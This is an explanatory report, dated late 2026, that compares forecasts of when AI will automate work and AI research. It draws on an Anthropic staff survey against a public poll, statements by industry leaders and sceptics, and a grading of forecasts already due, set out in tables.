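In August 2026, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff and had Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, on average, while American workers expected 28%. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* ("Anthropic, 91% of staff see a Nobel-level AI by 2030") explains that these are percentages of the hours people now spend on their jobs.

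Different jobs explain only a little of the gap between staff and the public. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work, and those among them who used AI regularly expected 40%. The groups largely agree about today's AI. About a quarter of each thought it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. They disagree about how fast it will improve. Nine in ten staff expected AI to do such a study by itself by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

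Like others at AI companies, Anthropic's staff have seen unreleased models but also have a stake in their employer's success. If seeing those models were the main reason for their optimism, they should also have rated current AI much more highly than the public did.

An average of 75% is well short of full automation. It would leave an engineer who works 40 hours a week with ten hours of work that AI couldn't do, though some staff presumably expect to have none. Staff expected AI to do more of the work of developing new models, their company's main business. Their median answer was that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* ("Anthropic internal survey"), a Chinese news report.

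That report also says most of the staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030. Their answers implied economic growth of 17.1% that year, and the public's implied 5.4%. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast only 3.5% for 2050, even after rapid AI progress. Yet 95% of Anthropic's staff thought their company would employ more people within a year.

### What company leaders and sceptics say

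Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has brought forward his estimate for AGI twice in a year. In December 2025, he said it could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and he now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide. He acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, so his remarks may not be purely forecasts.

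Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2026 that AI able to improve itself fully was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he relied partly on TasteVal, a test of judgement in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the test's baseline, set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. But the test has only eight tasks, and it measures how well an AI designs experiments and interprets their results, not whether it can choose a worthwhile problem.

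OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and said it was "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. Companies may set targets they expect to miss, to motivate staff or attract investors. Anthropic officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praised the company for making a prediction at all, but called the prediction imprecise and unlikely to come true.

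Anthropic also told prospective shareholders, in the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks Anthropic has already met it. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing, so the statement deserves more weight than one made in an interview. However, it is about the speed of progress, not when AI could do every job.

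Sceptics more often give reasons than dates. Naam disputes the measurements behind the early forecasts but gives no year of his own, and Yann LeCun argues that general AI needs a different design, which somebody could invent next year or in thirty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts see about a 40% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2065, after allowing for the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of American adults in Anthropic's survey thought AI would never be able to do it.

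### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check a forecast of general AI for 2028 or 2050. According to RAND's report, the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show who is well calibrated, meaning whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. But some forecasts of smaller steps have reached their target dates, or nearly have.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was too cautious about METR's benchmark. In April 2026, the longest task that any AI could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The panel's experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. That was already above the public's forecast and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

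The experts also gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, which would take less than six months at four months per doubling. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's best models may already be there. If benchmark horizons are 33 times the 16 minutes he finds on OpenAI's real tasks, they are nearly nine hours. But that figure is an estimate from the capabilities index, and METR hasn't measured it.

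*AI 2027* at first erred in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions had gone at about 65% of the forecast pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario was deliberately faster than the team's central forecast, so somewhat slower progress is not a major forecasting failure. When it was published, one of the team described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as something like an 80th-percentile fast outcome, and Kokotajlo's own median for an intelligence explosion was 2028.

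By November, the same team's forecast of how much AI would speed up research looked too cautious. If METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates Kokotajlo partly relies on, had also expected too little, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks they should have expected more, since Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report.

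Redwood Research admits a similar mistake. It had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, and now thinks it is about 20 times as long.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on METR's 80% horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too slow |
| *AI 2027* on its measurable predictions | The scenario's pace | About 65%, later 75%, of that pace | Too fast |
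| Kokotajlo's model on AI's speed-up of research | Under 4% chance of 1.7 times by November 2026 | About 1.7 times, if METR is right | Too slow |
| Redwood on easily checked software tasks | 4 times METR's horizon | About 20 times | Too slow |

Most of these forecasters underestimated AI, but there are only four forecasts, all about software or AI research, where AI has improved fastest. Judging two of them depends on how one interprets evidence from inside a single company. None of the four tests whether AI can take over a job such as the shop engineer's.

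### The same dates, sorted by what they predict

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate forecasts about AI research from forecasts about all work.

| What AI would have to do | Whose forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an AI company's coders | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Replace an AI company's coders | Halstead, August 2026 | 60% by January 2030 |
| Complete AI research projects lasting months | Chan and colleagues | Mid-2028 |
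| Improve itself fully | Clark | 2027 |
| Replace an AI company's researchers | Lifland and colleagues | 2027 |
| Pass a set of tests, no robot needed | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| Pass harder tests and build a model car | Metaculus | October 2032 |
| Reach AGI, loosely defined | Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 |
| Do all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Outperform most professionals at 90% of desk tasks | The panel's experts | About 40% by 2050 |
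| Do every task, including physical ones | AI Impacts' researchers | 50% by 2042 |
| Do every job | AI Impacts' researchers | 50% by 2098 |

The dates for AI research all fall within a few years of one another, but they are not independent estimates, because the forecasters read and comment on each other's work. Kokotajlo's estimates partly follow Lifland's and Greenblatt's, and Cotra thanks all three for their comments on her article.

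Two of the forecasts are about nearly the same thing, AI that can do the world's desk work, which would include the cognitive part of operations. Lifland and colleagues give this a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts give it about 20% by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give the higher probability despite setting the higher standard of skill, so definitions can't explain the difference. Their AI has to beat top experts at virtually everything, while the panel's has to beat a very good professional at nine tasks in ten.

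Other details explain a few years at most. The panel counts AGI as having arrived only when it is on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour and half the panel agrees that it exists. The experts also answered six months before METR's report, and nobody told them to rule out a deliberate slowdown. RAND's report finds that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Anthropic's staff fall somewhere in between, since they expect AI to be unable to do a quarter of their own work in 2030.

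The experts may have underestimated near-term progress, but this explains little of the gap. If AI reaches the eight-hour mark in late 2026 instead of 2030, their forecast was three or four years too late. Moving their other dates earlier by the same amount would change 2050 to about 2046. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens after AI becomes good at software and research, particularly whether it would then learn the rest of desk work in months or in decades.
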